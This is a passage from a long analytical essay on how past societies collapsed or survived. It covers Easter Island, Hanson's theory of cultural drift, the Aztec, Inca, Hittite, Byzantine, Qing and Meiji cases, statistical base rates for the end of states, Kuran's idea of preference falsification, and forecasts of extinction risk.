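The islanders did lose their forest. They probably cut and burned many of the trees, and the rats that arrived with the first settlers ate the palm nuts. The islanders responded by growing sweet potatoes in gardens covered with broken rock, which kept moisture in and added nutrients to the soil. In another 2024 study, Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map these gardens and estimated that the gardens could have supported only about 3,000 people, which is close to early European estimates of the island's population. A visitor who saw the bare hills and fallen statues could still easily imagine that a much larger population had destroyed itself.

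The case is also a reason for caution about the evidence for other collapses. Ruins show that people stopped using a place, but not whether they died, moved or changed how they lived, so anyone who already believes that societies destroy themselves can interpret almost any ruin as proof.

### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that modern civilisation is failing to adapt and that hardly anyone has noticed. *Our Big Oops* starts from the theory that humans succeeded by copying useful behaviour from each other. Cultures with harmful habits used to shrink or die, and neighbours with better habits replaced them. Hanson compares this process to steering a car. The driver can stay on the road by seeing it and responding in time, but will crash if the road twists too quickly or the steering is too loose.

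He thinks that four conditions have worsened over the last three centuries:

- **Variety.** Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites now largely share a single culture.
- **Selection.** War, famine and disease rarely destroy a culture any more.
- **Outside change.** The world economy used to double about every thousand years, and now does so in less than twenty.
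- **Change from within.** People admire activists who change social norms, but the activists don't choose their causes by asking what will help a culture last.

Hanson's worry is limited to norms that a person can't easily change alone, such as those about marriage, education and how many children to have. Companies still copy good technology quickly, because one company can try something without everyone else having to agree. His main evidence is falling birth rates. He is less sure about other possible symptoms, such as mental illness and excessive regulation.

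Cultural drift is hard to notice because rich societies can make mistakes for a long time without suffering much. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that a culture can therefore drift a long way before anything corrects it. A peasant village that stopped having children in 1700 would soon have lost its land to the next village, but a rich country with the same problem can carry on for generations.

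His best guess is something like the fall of Rome. In *This Too Shall Pass*, he lists ten past civilisations and finds a median population decline of over 80%, with a median of about 250 years from peak to trough. A similar decline today would leave about 1.6 billion people. He expects innovation to stall as the population shrinks, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to come to dominate the world.

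Ten civilisations are weak evidence, especially since people remember most of them partly because they fell. Hanson also counts Rome and Byzantium separately, although Byzantium was the half of the Roman Empire that survived. Spanish invaders conquered the Aztecs and the Incas, and Hanson accepts that outside invasion is much less likely to bring down a global civilisation, but says most other popular explanations for past collapses could still apply.

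*Civs Rot* infers that culture goes wrong first. Civilisations generally start to decline while they are still rich and united, so the paper concludes that the cause must be something other than poverty or division, and calls it "culture". But it doesn't measure culture separately. Drought, disease or exhausted mines could also make a rich and united society start to decline, and this argument would make them hard to tell apart from cultural decay.

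### Rome and the Amish

Hanson's closest comparison is with the Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. Fifteen doublings multiply a group by about 33,000, which would turn 1,000 people into 33 million. The Amish have grown at the same rate for over a century and now number about 400,000. Twelve more doublings, or 240 years, would bring them to 1.6 billion.

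The Christians grew largely by converting adults, though, while the Amish grow almost entirely by having children and keeping them in the community. Amish growth would have to continue at the same rate even after they ran out of cheap farmland and had to govern the countries that now protect them. Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference over twelve doublings. If the population doubled every thirty years instead, it would reach only about 100 million in the same period.

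The rise of Christianity was also a separate event from the fall of the western empire. Emperors adopted the religion in the fourth century, and the state survived in the East for more than a thousand years afterward. Some Romans saw the cultural change coming and tried to stop it. Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians in 303, and the emperor Julian tried to revive the old religion in the early 360s. Both failed, but it is hard to argue that Rome would have lasted longer if they had succeeded.

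*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the question of whose problem cultural drift is supposed to be. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, cultural evolution seems to be working as it should. Hanson answered that people value things about their culture that its successors would discard, and that Romans who loved their culture had the same reason to protect it. That is a good reason to care, but it makes the argument a defence of particular values, such as open inquiry, rather than of humanity's ability to adapt.

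*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Hanson's interviewer wrote afterwards, finds the forecast about innovation the weakest part of his argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, who developed one of the main ones, says his results "are not a forecast". The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend much less on the number of people. Hanson grants that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing if it came early enough. He doubts it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left, a view the essay reasonably considers too pessimistic given recent progress in AI.

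If Hanson is right, the problem has passed Diamond's second stage, at least for him, and is stuck at the third. Each solution the essay describes conflicts with something people value. Governments could encourage isolated communities with unusual customs, but most people dislike cults. They could let profit-seeking companies shape marriage and education, which many would find repellent. More war and poverty would restore the old selection pressures, but Hanson acknowledges that they would do severe harm.

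He compares the situation to a ship heading for an iceberg. Passengers can fight over the wheel or look for a lifeboat, and he suspects that they can save only a few of the things they care about. The interviewer suggests that people who want to preserve the search for truth could build monasteries, as earlier generations did. Medieval monks preserved much of the surviving Latin literature by copying it, and they could do that without persuading anyone else to change course.

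## Societies hit by sudden pressures

A Spanish force landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519, and the Aztec ruler Moctezuma had less than seven months to respond before it reached his capital. A sudden threat like this is easier to notice than a slow fall in rainfall, but people have to respond with the soldiers, food stores and alliances they already have.

Most societies coped well with the ordinary dangers of their region. Izdebski, Haldon and Filipkowski (2022), in *Perspectives on Public Policy in Societal-Environmental Crises*, point out that people expected bad weather, occasional floods and short droughts, and dealt with them as part of the yearly routine. An unfamiliar danger, or a familiar one on a much larger scale, could overwhelm those routines. It could also start a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part of a system makes the parts that depend on it fail too. For example,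 a drought may empty a king's granaries, leaving him unable to feed his sailors, and pirates then close the sea route that would have brought in more grain.

### The Aztec Empire

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan, that took tribute from several hundred towns in what is now central Mexico. It usually left local rulers in office. This meant the empire took few resources to run, but also that a subject town could change sides with its government and soldiers intact.

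Moctezuma knew a good deal about the newcomers. His envoys met their leader, Hernán Cortés, on the coast and brought back paintings of the ships, horses and guns. By October, he also knew that the Spaniards, who had landed with about 500 soldiers, had allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. He didn't know how many more ships would follow, or that Europeans carried diseases to which nobody in Mexico had any resistance. (The story that he took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl comes from accounts written decades later, and most specialists now doubt it.)

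Moctezuma could have attacked the Spaniards in the mountains, blocked the causeways into his island capital, or let them in. His brother Cuitláhuac reportedly advised against the last option. Moctezuma received them as guests on 8 November, and within about a week they had taken him hostage. A few hundred men in the middle of a huge foreign city were in great danger themselves, so the decision was less foolish than it looks now. When fighting broke out the following summer, Moctezuma died, and the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds of them in one night.

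Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in the autumn of 1520. It killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, after about 80 days in power. During his reign he had tried to make an alliance with Tlaxcala, whose leaders debated his offer and turned it down. In 1521 Cortés besieged the city with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, including many from Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities. They cut off the fresh water, and after about eleven weeks they captured the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc.

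*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models how loyalty can vanish this quickly. In the model, a state's factions put resources into a common pool, and the most powerful factions take a growing share of it. A faction can leave, though it loses something by doing so. The pool then shrinks for those who stay, so each departure makes the next one more attractive. The modelled state is least stable when its leaders have the most power. A single departure usually does little harm, but it can set off a cascade once enough inequality has built up.

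Small differences can decide whether a cascade happens. Suppose one of ten subject towns will rebel alone, a second will rebel once one other town has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will rebel. But if the second town will rebel only after two others have, the revolt stops at the first. An emperor could hardly have told these two situations apart the day before the revolt.

Lawson and Oak didn't fit their model to data. The Aztec cascade began when outsiders, the Spaniards, made rebellion less dangerous for towns that already resented paying tribute.

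### The Inca Empire

The Inca Empire, which stretched along the Andes from Ecuador to central Chile, had a much more centralised government. In the 1520s an epidemic, possibly smallpox spreading ahead of the Spaniards, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war. Atahualpa won it in 1532, just as Francisco Pizarro was marching inland with 168 men.

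Atahualpa's informants told him that the Spaniards were few and not very dangerous. He had an army of tens of thousands near Cajamarca and could have attacked them on the mountain paths. Instead he let them come, apparently planning to capture them and keep their horses. He seems to have heard nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlan eleven years earlier, while Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized Moctezuma. On 16 November, Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, most unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed about 2,000 or more, and captured him without losing a man.

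The army did not attack, because Atahualpa was still giving the orders and wanted to buy his freedom. He also had Huáscar killed. The Spaniards took an enormous ransom in gold and silver, executed Atahualpa in 1533, and won over many of Huáscar's supporters. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, also joined the Spaniards. The invaders now used the empire's roads and full storehouses.

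In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, led a huge revolt but failed to retake the capital, Cuzco. He withdrew to the mountains, where a small Inca state lasted until 1572. A better decision at Cajamarca might not have saved the empire from later expeditions and epidemics, but it could have given the Inca more time to learn how to fight the Spaniards. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, learned to use horses and kept much of their land independent until the late nineteenth century.

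### The Late Bronze Age collapse

In the thirteenth century BC, the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East traded heavily with one another. Much of the tin they needed to make bronze, for example, came from what is now Afghanistan. Soon after 1200 BC, the government of the Hittite Empire in Anatolia disappeared, as did the Mycenaean palaces in Greece and the rich Syrian port of Ugarit.

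In *Resilience and Rebirth*, the archaeologist Cline (2024) concludes that each area fell at a slightly different time and recovered in its own way. He blames drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and probably rebellion. Bardi and colleagues contrast this kind of explanation, in which several things go wrong at once, with single-cause theories such as Tainter's. Some of the shocks also made others worse. Hungry people migrated or turned to piracy, piracy disrupted trade, and rulers who lost trade had less money for soldiers.

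Trade can protect cities from small shocks but spread the damage from large ones. Suppose that ten cities each grow 100 units of grain and need 90. If one city loses half its harvest, the others have more than enough to make up the shortage. If four cities lose half, the ten together have 800 units and need 900. Sharing equally gives each city 80 units. If each government needs at least 85 units to keep order, all ten fall, whereas six would have survived without trade.

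*Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model of the Bronze Age network in which losing as few as two places could bring down the whole system. This sequence of collapse is plausible, but archaeologists can't date the destruction of most cities precisely enough to check it. Megiddo, in what is now Israel, has dozens of radiocarbon dates, yet estimates of when it was destroyed range from about 1177 to 1130 BC or later.

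The Hittite evidence is more precise. In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) studied juniper logs from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. They treated the narrowest 6.25% of rings as signs of a disastrous harvest, because a nearby weather station recorded too little rain for cereals in about that share of modern years. Between about 1270 and 1135 BC, such years were consecutive only once, from 1198 to 1196 BC, give or take three years.

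Farmers in the region generally aimed to store enough to survive one bad year. Three in a row would have exhausted their stores, and Hattusa was too far inland for carts to bring in enough grain. The court abandoned the city before it burned.

If such bad years came independently, three in a row would begin only about once in 4,000 years. The tree rings show three such runs in 700 years, so anyone who expected a normal year after a bad one was taking a larger risk than they knew. The rings may exaggerate how often bad years cluster, since a tree weakened by one drought may also grow slowly the next year. Manning and colleagues call the drought a potential tipping point for a state that also faced rivals at home and abroad, though the timing doesn't prove that it ended the empire.

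Some archaeologists think the collapse was less dramatic. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, Millek examined 153 supposed destructions from around 1200 BC and concluded that 94 were misdated, rested on little evidence, or never happened. He thinks war and earthquakes mattered less, and the Bronze Age ended more slowly, than most accounts claim. His findings make a sudden wave of burning cities much less likely. But Cline is right that calling the period a "transformation" can hide how much people suffered, and the Hittite and Mycenaean political systems did end.

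Other states survived. Assyria and Babylonia kept their kings and writing, though they took centuries to regain their former power. Egypt kept its pharaohs but lost its empire. Its officials in Canaan had responded to the drought by breeding hardier cattle and growing more grain, without knowing how long the drought would last. The ports of Phoenicia, in what is now Lebanon, prospered, partly because Ugarit was no longer there to compete.

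Science News' *'After 1177 B.C.' describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a review of Cline's book, lists several emergency plans, strong defences, dependable water and contented workers among the features of resilient societies. These are sensible, but Cline admits that people could have said so without studying the Bronze Age. The list is also hard to test, because it is easy to call a society's defences strong once one knows that it survived.

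### How the Byzantine Empire survived

Between 634 and 642, Arab armies took Syria and Egypt from the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire. These and other losses left it with about a third of its former territory and perhaps a quarter of its revenue. It also lost the Egyptian grain that had fed Constantinople. The Persian Empire faced the same enemy and had fallen by 651. Few people then could have had good reason to expect Constantinople to last another eight centuries.

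BMCR's *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016), a review of the historian John Haldon's book, summarises his explanation of how the empire survived. The emperors kept collecting taxes and paying an army, but in new ways. They pulled the army back from the lost provinces and spread it across Anatolia, where it could live partly on local supplies. The army could no longer keep raiders out, so it held fortified places and reoccupied others after the raiders left.

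Farming changed too. Pollen from lake beds shows that people farmed less in the areas that suffered most from war, and shifted from olives and walnuts towards grain and livestock, which were more useful to an army. Anatolia also happened to be wetter than usual, which helped.

Provincial leaders could have made their own deals with the caliphs, the rulers of the new Arab empire. Haldon thinks most stayed loyal because their careers and status increasingly depended on the emperor's court. They also believed that God had appointed the emperor to lead a Christian people, so those who despised an emperor usually wanted to replace him with a better one. Loyalty was weaker in North Africa, where the governor declared himself emperor in 646 or 647. Arab raiders killed him the following year, and the empire lost the province for good by the end of the century.

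Haldon's account differs somewhat from Tainter's view that the empire survived by becoming simpler. The empire became much smaller and poorer, but in some ways the emperor controlled what remained more tightly than before.

The empire's rulers also benefited from inherited advantages and luck. Mountains protected Anatolia, and the sea and enormous walls protected Constantinople, whereas Persia's capital, on the plains of Iraq, fell within a few years. Civil wars also distracted the caliphs in the 650s and 680s. Without these advantages, the same reforms might have failed.

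No emperor seems to have designed the new system as a whole, but piecemeal responses were enough for Byzantium to survive. *Lessons from the past, policies for the future* (Haldon, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2020) finds that people in past crises did recognise dangers and respond appropriately, but usually in one area at a time and within the limits of their culture and resources.

### China and Japan

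Britain defeated Qing China in the First Opium War (1839–1842) and forced it to open more ports to trade. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with four warships and made similar demands. In 1895 a modernised Japan defeated China. A popular explanation is that China, unlike Japan, was too proud to recognise the danger.

Many Chinese officials studied the foreign powers that threatened their country. Lin Zexu, who led the campaign against British opium, hired translators to read foreign newspapers. Soon after the First Opium War, his friend Wei Yuan published a long study of foreign countries that urged China to learn Western military techniques. It was later read eagerly in Japan. From 1861, Qing officials built arsenals, shipyards and language schools, and they sent 120 boys to study in the United States. In the 1870s, the army reconquered the vast western region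 of Xinjiang. By 1894, the northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than anything in the Japanese navy, and many foreign observers expected China to win its war with Japan.

China's reformers faced much greater obstacles than their Japanese counterparts. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people. The Qing dynasty survived because provincial officials raised their own armies and taxes, but this weakened its control over both. Some of the same officials then built the new arsenals and fleets. In 1884, the French destroyed the fleet at Fuzhou in less than an hour, and the commander of the northern fleet kept his best ships away. Ten years later, the northern fleet fought Japan with little help from China's other fleets.

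The dynasty also had trouble raising money, because it had largely frozen its land taxes in the early eighteenth century and the population then more than doubled. Officials still won their posts by passing examinations on the Confucian classics, so ambitious young men had little reason to study engineering. The ruling family belonged to the Manchu minority and had reason to fear reforms that would give more power to the Chinese majority.

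Japan had more warning because Dutch merchants told its government, the Tokugawa shogunate, about China's defeat and later about Perry's expedition. The shogunate's chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, unusually asked the lords of Japan's more than 200 domains what to do. They disagreed, and his question showed them that the shogunate was unsure. The shogunate opened the ports, founded a naval school and began a modern shipyard. In 1868, an alliance led by the Satsuma and Chōshū domains overthrew it in the emperor's name.

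The new Meiji government changed institutions that the shogunate had depended on. It abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873, and ended hereditary payments to the samurai, the warrior class, in 1876. Many samurai lost their income and status, and some rebelled in 1877, but the new conscript army defeated them.

The Japanese government that faced Perry fell within 15 years, while the Qing dynasty lasted 70 years after its first defeat by Britain. The early collapse may have helped Japan, because the new rulers had less reason to protect the old arrangements. The fighting that brought them to power killed only about 8,000 people, and no foreign power used it to invade. Western governments were also more interested in China, and the United States was busy with its own civil war from 1861 to 1865.

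The Qing eventually attempted similar reforms. In 1898 the emperor issued many decrees, but after 103 days the dowager empress Cixi took power and cancelled most of them. After another foreign invasion in 1900, she approved many of the same changes. The government abolished the old examinations in 1905 and allowed elected provincial assemblies in 1909. Many assembly members supported the revolution that ended the dynasty in 1912. Reform probably came too late to save the dynasty, and the assemblies gave its opponents a place to organise.

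One society's successful adaptation can be a shock to others. Japan's was a disaster for some of its neighbours, as it took Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910. Assyria had also recovered from the Bronze Age collapse largely by conquest.

### Comparing the cases

A few famous cases chosen because they are interesting can't show what makes societies collapse or survive. *Navigating polycrisis* similarly argues that research on past environmental crises usually concentrates on a few well-known collapses, so little of it applies elsewhere.

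Patterns are also easy to find in so few cases. Take the Aztecs, Incas, Hittites, Byzantines, Qing and Japanese, and suppose that three count as survivors. If a coin toss decided whether each society had some irrelevant trait, the trait would have a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the survivors from the others. A historian who considered 50 such traits would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that did. The cases are more useful for disproving simple explanations than for finding them.

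Time helps only societies that can act. Atahualpa had a few months to respond, and Byzantium had decades. The Qing had 52 years between the end of the First Opium War and the start of the First Sino-Japanese War, much longer than the Meiji government needed to transform Japan.

Food reserves can determine whether a society survives a sudden shock. Larger grain stores might have helped the Hittites through three years of drought. But reserves can also help an invader, as when the Inca's full storehouses fed Pizarro's army.

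Internal division ruined the Aztecs and the Incas, whose enemies at home joined the invaders. Japan also had a civil war, in which both sides bought foreign weapons but neither brought in a foreign army. The danger seems greatest when the losing side in a quarrel prefers outsiders to its rivals.

A willingness to change institutions helps explain why Byzantium and Meiji Japan succeeded. The Qing changed their weapons much faster than they changed their taxes or the way they chose officials. But change can also bring down a government, as it did the shogunate and the Qing, so their leaders had some reason to hesitate.

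Slow weakening had left most of these societies vulnerable before they suddenly fell. The Aztecs had made enemies by collecting tribute for about 90 years. The Incas had no fixed rule for choosing the next emperor, so an emperor's death could start a war. The Hittites had cleared much of the land around Hattusa, which eroded the soil, and their cities depended on large grain harvests in a dry region. Such weaknesses did not make collapse certain. Byzantium survived the Arab invasions even though it had suffered repeated outbreaks of plague since 541 and had just finished a 26-year war with Persia.

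These older weaknesses would have been easier to deal with before the shock. When Cuitláhuac offered Tlaxcala an alliance in 1520, its leaders could choose between him and Cortés. An Aztec ruler who made a generous offer ten years earlier would not have had to compete with the Spaniards.

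## What the historical record says about the odds

Several research teams have collected hundreds of cases rather than only a few famous ones. Their results help test the common pessimistic argument that because every past civilisation fell, this one probably will too.

### Whether states wear out

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) asked whether pre-modern states became more likely to end as they grew older. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that had reached it ended soon afterwards. If age made no difference, a state would be as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found that age made no difference.

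Scheffer's team had far more cases. According to BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), one of their databases covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and the other covered 291. In both, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern held even without dynasties, which often end in quarrels over the succession. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this levelling off with people's risk of dying, which doubles every six or seven years. A few states lasted for millennia.

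An "end" can mean a change of regime as well as a complete collapse, though. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) counts Rome's change from republic to empire and the coups that put new dynasties on the Chinese throne. It leaves out 30 societies, including the Maya and Easter Island, two of the most famous examples of collapse, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. Some changes of regime are also improvements. For example, the English state did better after the 1688 coup that replaced James II with William and Mary, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

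The age pattern may not hold everywhere either. *Cliophysics*, a study of African states, found that in some countries the risk of political change was high at first, then fell, and later rose again.

Even if all the endings had been disasters, the figures would not mean that people alive at any particular time faced long odds. If states last 200 years on average and face the same risk every year, a state has about a 5% chance of ending in the next decade and 22% in the next fifty years. In most decades nearly all pre-modern states survived, although almost every one ended eventually.

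### Learning from earlier disasters

Riris, Silva and colleagues studied populations instead of states and went back 30,000 years in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). Prehistoric people left no censuses, so the researchers counted radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more people leave more remains to date. They fitted growth curves to data from 16 regions and looked for periods when the number of dates fell clearly below what the curves predicted.

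Riris and colleagues found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Only about a third of the downturns cut activity by more than half. In 40% of the downturns, activity was back to at least 90% of its earlier level by the end. Populations that had downturns more often suffered shallower ones and recovered more fully. Frequency explained 46% of the variation in how well populations withstood a downturn and 29% of the variation in how well they recovered. The researchers suggest that survivors learned more about their land and formed stronger networks for sharing what they knew.

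It is hard to know how much of the reported link between frequent downturns and shallow ones is real, because the way the study measured frequency may produce some of it. For each downturn, the study divided the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of that downturn. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 6 if it lasts 500. This makes short downturns count as frequent ones, and short downturns also have less time to become deep.

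By contrast, the BBC article describes research finding that the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. The two findings are compatible if populations learn from disasters over thousands of years while political systems weaken over a few centuries. Repeated crises would then be a fairly good sign for a region's people, even though they would be a bad sign for its rulers.

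Size protects a society less than one might expect. If births and deaths were independent of each other, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out in a large population, and a society with 100 times as many people would have a growth rate only a tenth as volatile. Hamilton and Walker (2025) tested this in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, using census figures for 228 indigenous populations in Brazil, the earliest from 1749. They found that growth rates in populations 100 times larger were still about a third as volatile.

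One explanation is that people in the same society share food, land and diseases, so bad luck often strikes many of them at once. In a model of this effect, a society of 10,000 people fluctuates as much as 100 independent people would. Cooperation protects each person from small misfortunes, but it also makes people's fortunes depend on one another.

Most of these populations had only a few hundred members, so the findings may not apply to a society as large as the Roman Empire. Hamilton and Walker also measured swings in growth rather than collapses, and the populations were growing by about 3% a year on average. The study is a good reason not to assume that eight billion people are safe because of their numbers, but it can't be used to estimate how much danger they are in.

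### What happened to states in crisis

Daniel Hoyer, Peter Turchin and colleagues have been building a database of societies that came under severe internal strain, usually because living standards were falling and too many ambitious people were competing for power. Turchin summarised about 100 of these crises in *End Times* (2023). Three quarters led to revolution, civil war or both, and half reduced the population. In 60% of cases, the state was conquered by another state or broke up.

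Forty percent of the states survived, although Turchin found very few that escaped serious harm. His examples of success include Britain in the first half of the nineteenth century, which gave more people the vote and avoided a revolution, and Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. Whether Russia counts as a success depends on the end date, since revolutionaries killed the reforming tsar, Alexander II, in 1881, and the monarchy fell in 1917.

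The 60% figure probably exaggerates the danger, because a government that deals with discontent early may never have a crisis for historians to record. According to the BBC article, a later analysis of 168 crises found that the states involved had lasted about 201 years on average. This may not be independent support for the study of ageing states, because Resilience points out that Turchin's work draws on Seshat, a historical database that Scheffer's team also used.

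Luke Kemp, who worked on the ageing study, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that states built on domination become fragile as inequality grows, and that ordinary people often gained when such states fell. They no longer paid the state's taxes, some slaves went free, and skeletons suggest that people in several regions grew taller. Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* similarly suggests that life went on as normal for most people after the Mesopotamian empires of Akkad and Ur ended.

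Other scholars have a much darker view of collapse. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in 2005 that the end of Roman rule in the west made ordinary people much poorer. Good pottery and tiled roofs became rare, and cattle got smaller. Taller skeletons are also ambiguous evidence that life improved, since survivors of a disaster may eat better because fewer people share the land. Survivors of the Black Death in England earned higher wages for much the same reason.

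Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to be mild. Most people now depend on distant suppliers for food, and some governments have nuclear weapons. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that "self-termination is most likely". The number of past states that fell can't support this forecast by itself, because by Kemp's account their endings were a different kind of event. The forecast depends on his assessment of present dangers.

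### Choosing what to compare

A base rate is how often something happened in a class of comparable past cases. People estimating the odds that civilisation will survive the next century have to decide which cases are comparable, and their choice largely determines the answer.

| Comparison class | Record | Chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-modern states | Lasted about 200 years on average | 39% end within a century |
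| States in Turchin's crises | 60% died | 60% per crisis |
| Humanity, over its whole history | About 300,000 years without extinction | 0.03% in the next century |
| Humanity since the first atomic bomb | 81 years without extinction | 55% in the next century |

The first row assumes the same risk every year. The last two use a standard formula for events that have never happened. After n years without the event, the chance of getting through the next m years without it is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). For humanity since 1945, the chance of surviving the next 100 years is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of extinction.

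The last two figures are for the same event, which has never occurred, but one is more than 1,600 times the other. The long record is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout it, but much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. The short record covers the right period but contains very little information. Most of the 55% comes from the formula's starting assumption that every possible level of yearly risk is equally likely. Someone who used the formula on the first day of the atomic age would have put the chance of extinction within a century at 99%.

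The first two rows concern states. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of the Old World, only 30% of states collapsed because of internal crises, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Humanity has no neighbour to annex it, so most of these endings have no equivalent for our whole species. But all the largest empires in the simulation collapsed from within, which is less reassuring if you think of the modern world as one enormous society.

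*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates the risk of nuclear catastrophe from past close calls and the chance that one escalates. Only eight close calls qualify, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. If a close call happens once a decade and each has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the risk over a century is about 10%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the risk is about 1%. Nobody knows which chance of escalation is closer to the truth, because none of the close calls escalated.

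### Cases that nobody studies

Dagomar Degroot and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how past societies responded to changes in climate. They concluded that the field has several biases, including a tendency to look for disasters. They also collected examples of people who coped. Some moved, traded or changed how they governed themselves, and others found new opportunities. The Dutch Republic, for example, had its most prosperous period during some of the coldest decades of the Little Ice Age.

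Farms that stayed in use attract less attention than ruined cities. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, studied a remote upland site in the north of Ireland, where a harsh climate should have made farming precarious. They found that people kept using the site throughout the climate swings of the last thousand years.

Some studies exclude populations that avoided trouble. Riris and colleagues considered only regions where earlier researchers had reported a downturn, so their results show how populations recovered but not how often they avoided a downturn.

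The record can also make the past look safer than it was, because a small group that died out before it built anything lasting may have left no trace. Similarly, Hamilton and Walker could include only groups that survived long enough for someone to count them.

The problem is more extreme with extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Suppose there were 1,000 planets like Earth, and the people on each had a 50% chance of wiping themselves out within a century of inventing nuclear weapons. People would survive on about 500 of the planets and find no human extinction in their history. People on perfectly safe planets would find the same thing. Some philosophers conclude that humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence of how dangerous the past was. They call the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

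The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that humanity's survival is some evidence that the risk was low, because survival was more likely if it was, even though nobody could have observed extinction. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose, although he could never have noticed being killed. Thomas's argument seems right to the extent that survival was in doubt. But a yearly risk of 0.5% would still leave a 67% chance of surviving eighty years, so the evidence can't rule out risks that would be very serious over several centuries.

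### Surprised by one's own revolution

People inside a struggle may know things that no database contains, but they can also badly misjudge their chances. In 1989, communist governments fell across eastern Europe within a few months. Soon afterwards, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so quickly, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

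The economist Timur Kuran used this survey in "Now Out of Never" (1991) to argue that such surprises are normal. Under a repressive government, people hide their real views, which he calls preference falsification. One of his examples is Havel's greengrocer, who displays a communist slogan. Each person sees neighbours who appear loyal, concludes that opposition is rare, and stays quiet too, which misleads the neighbours in turn.

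Suppose that 70% of people want the government gone but only 1% say so. A dissident who counts open supporters will think the cause is hopeless. If some event makes protest a little safer, a few more people speak up, their example encourages others, and the hidden majority can appear within weeks. Even experienced revolutionaries underestimate their chances in this way. In January 1917, less than two months before the tsar abdicated, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution.

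Failed protests can also have unnoticed effects. In Lawson and Oak's model of collapsing states, a rebellion that fails to spread weakens the poorer factions that stayed loyal, which makes the next rebellion more likely to succeed.

Kuran's theory also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once a government has fallen, people who supported it have reason to say they always opposed it, so historians find plenty of evidence of long-standing discontent. That makes earlier dissidents seem less brave, and observers at the time more foolish, than they were.

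The theory gives people in a hopeless-looking movement a reason to doubt their pessimism, but it doesn't show that a hidden majority supports them. The Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests the same year the Berlin Wall fell. Some apparently popular rulers really are popular. In 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues tested support for Vladimir Putin by giving Russians a list of politicians and asking only how many they supported. Half of the respondents had Putin on their list, so the difference between the two groups' averages gave an estimate of his support without anyone having to admit opposing him. The estimate was about 80%, less than ten points below the result of asking people directly.

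The gap can be larger on other questions. In 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used the same method to measure Russian support for the war in Ukraine. They found that 53% supported it, still a majority but fewer than the 68% who expressed support openly.

Members of a resistance movement can also hide their doubts. If admitting that the plan is failing looks like disloyalty, they may overestimate how many of their comrades will take part. An underground leader could therefore overestimate support within the movement even while underestimating it in the country as a whole.

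### Forecasters who can't agree

Estimates of the risk of human extinction vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead, and most of the others were experts on particular dangers. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

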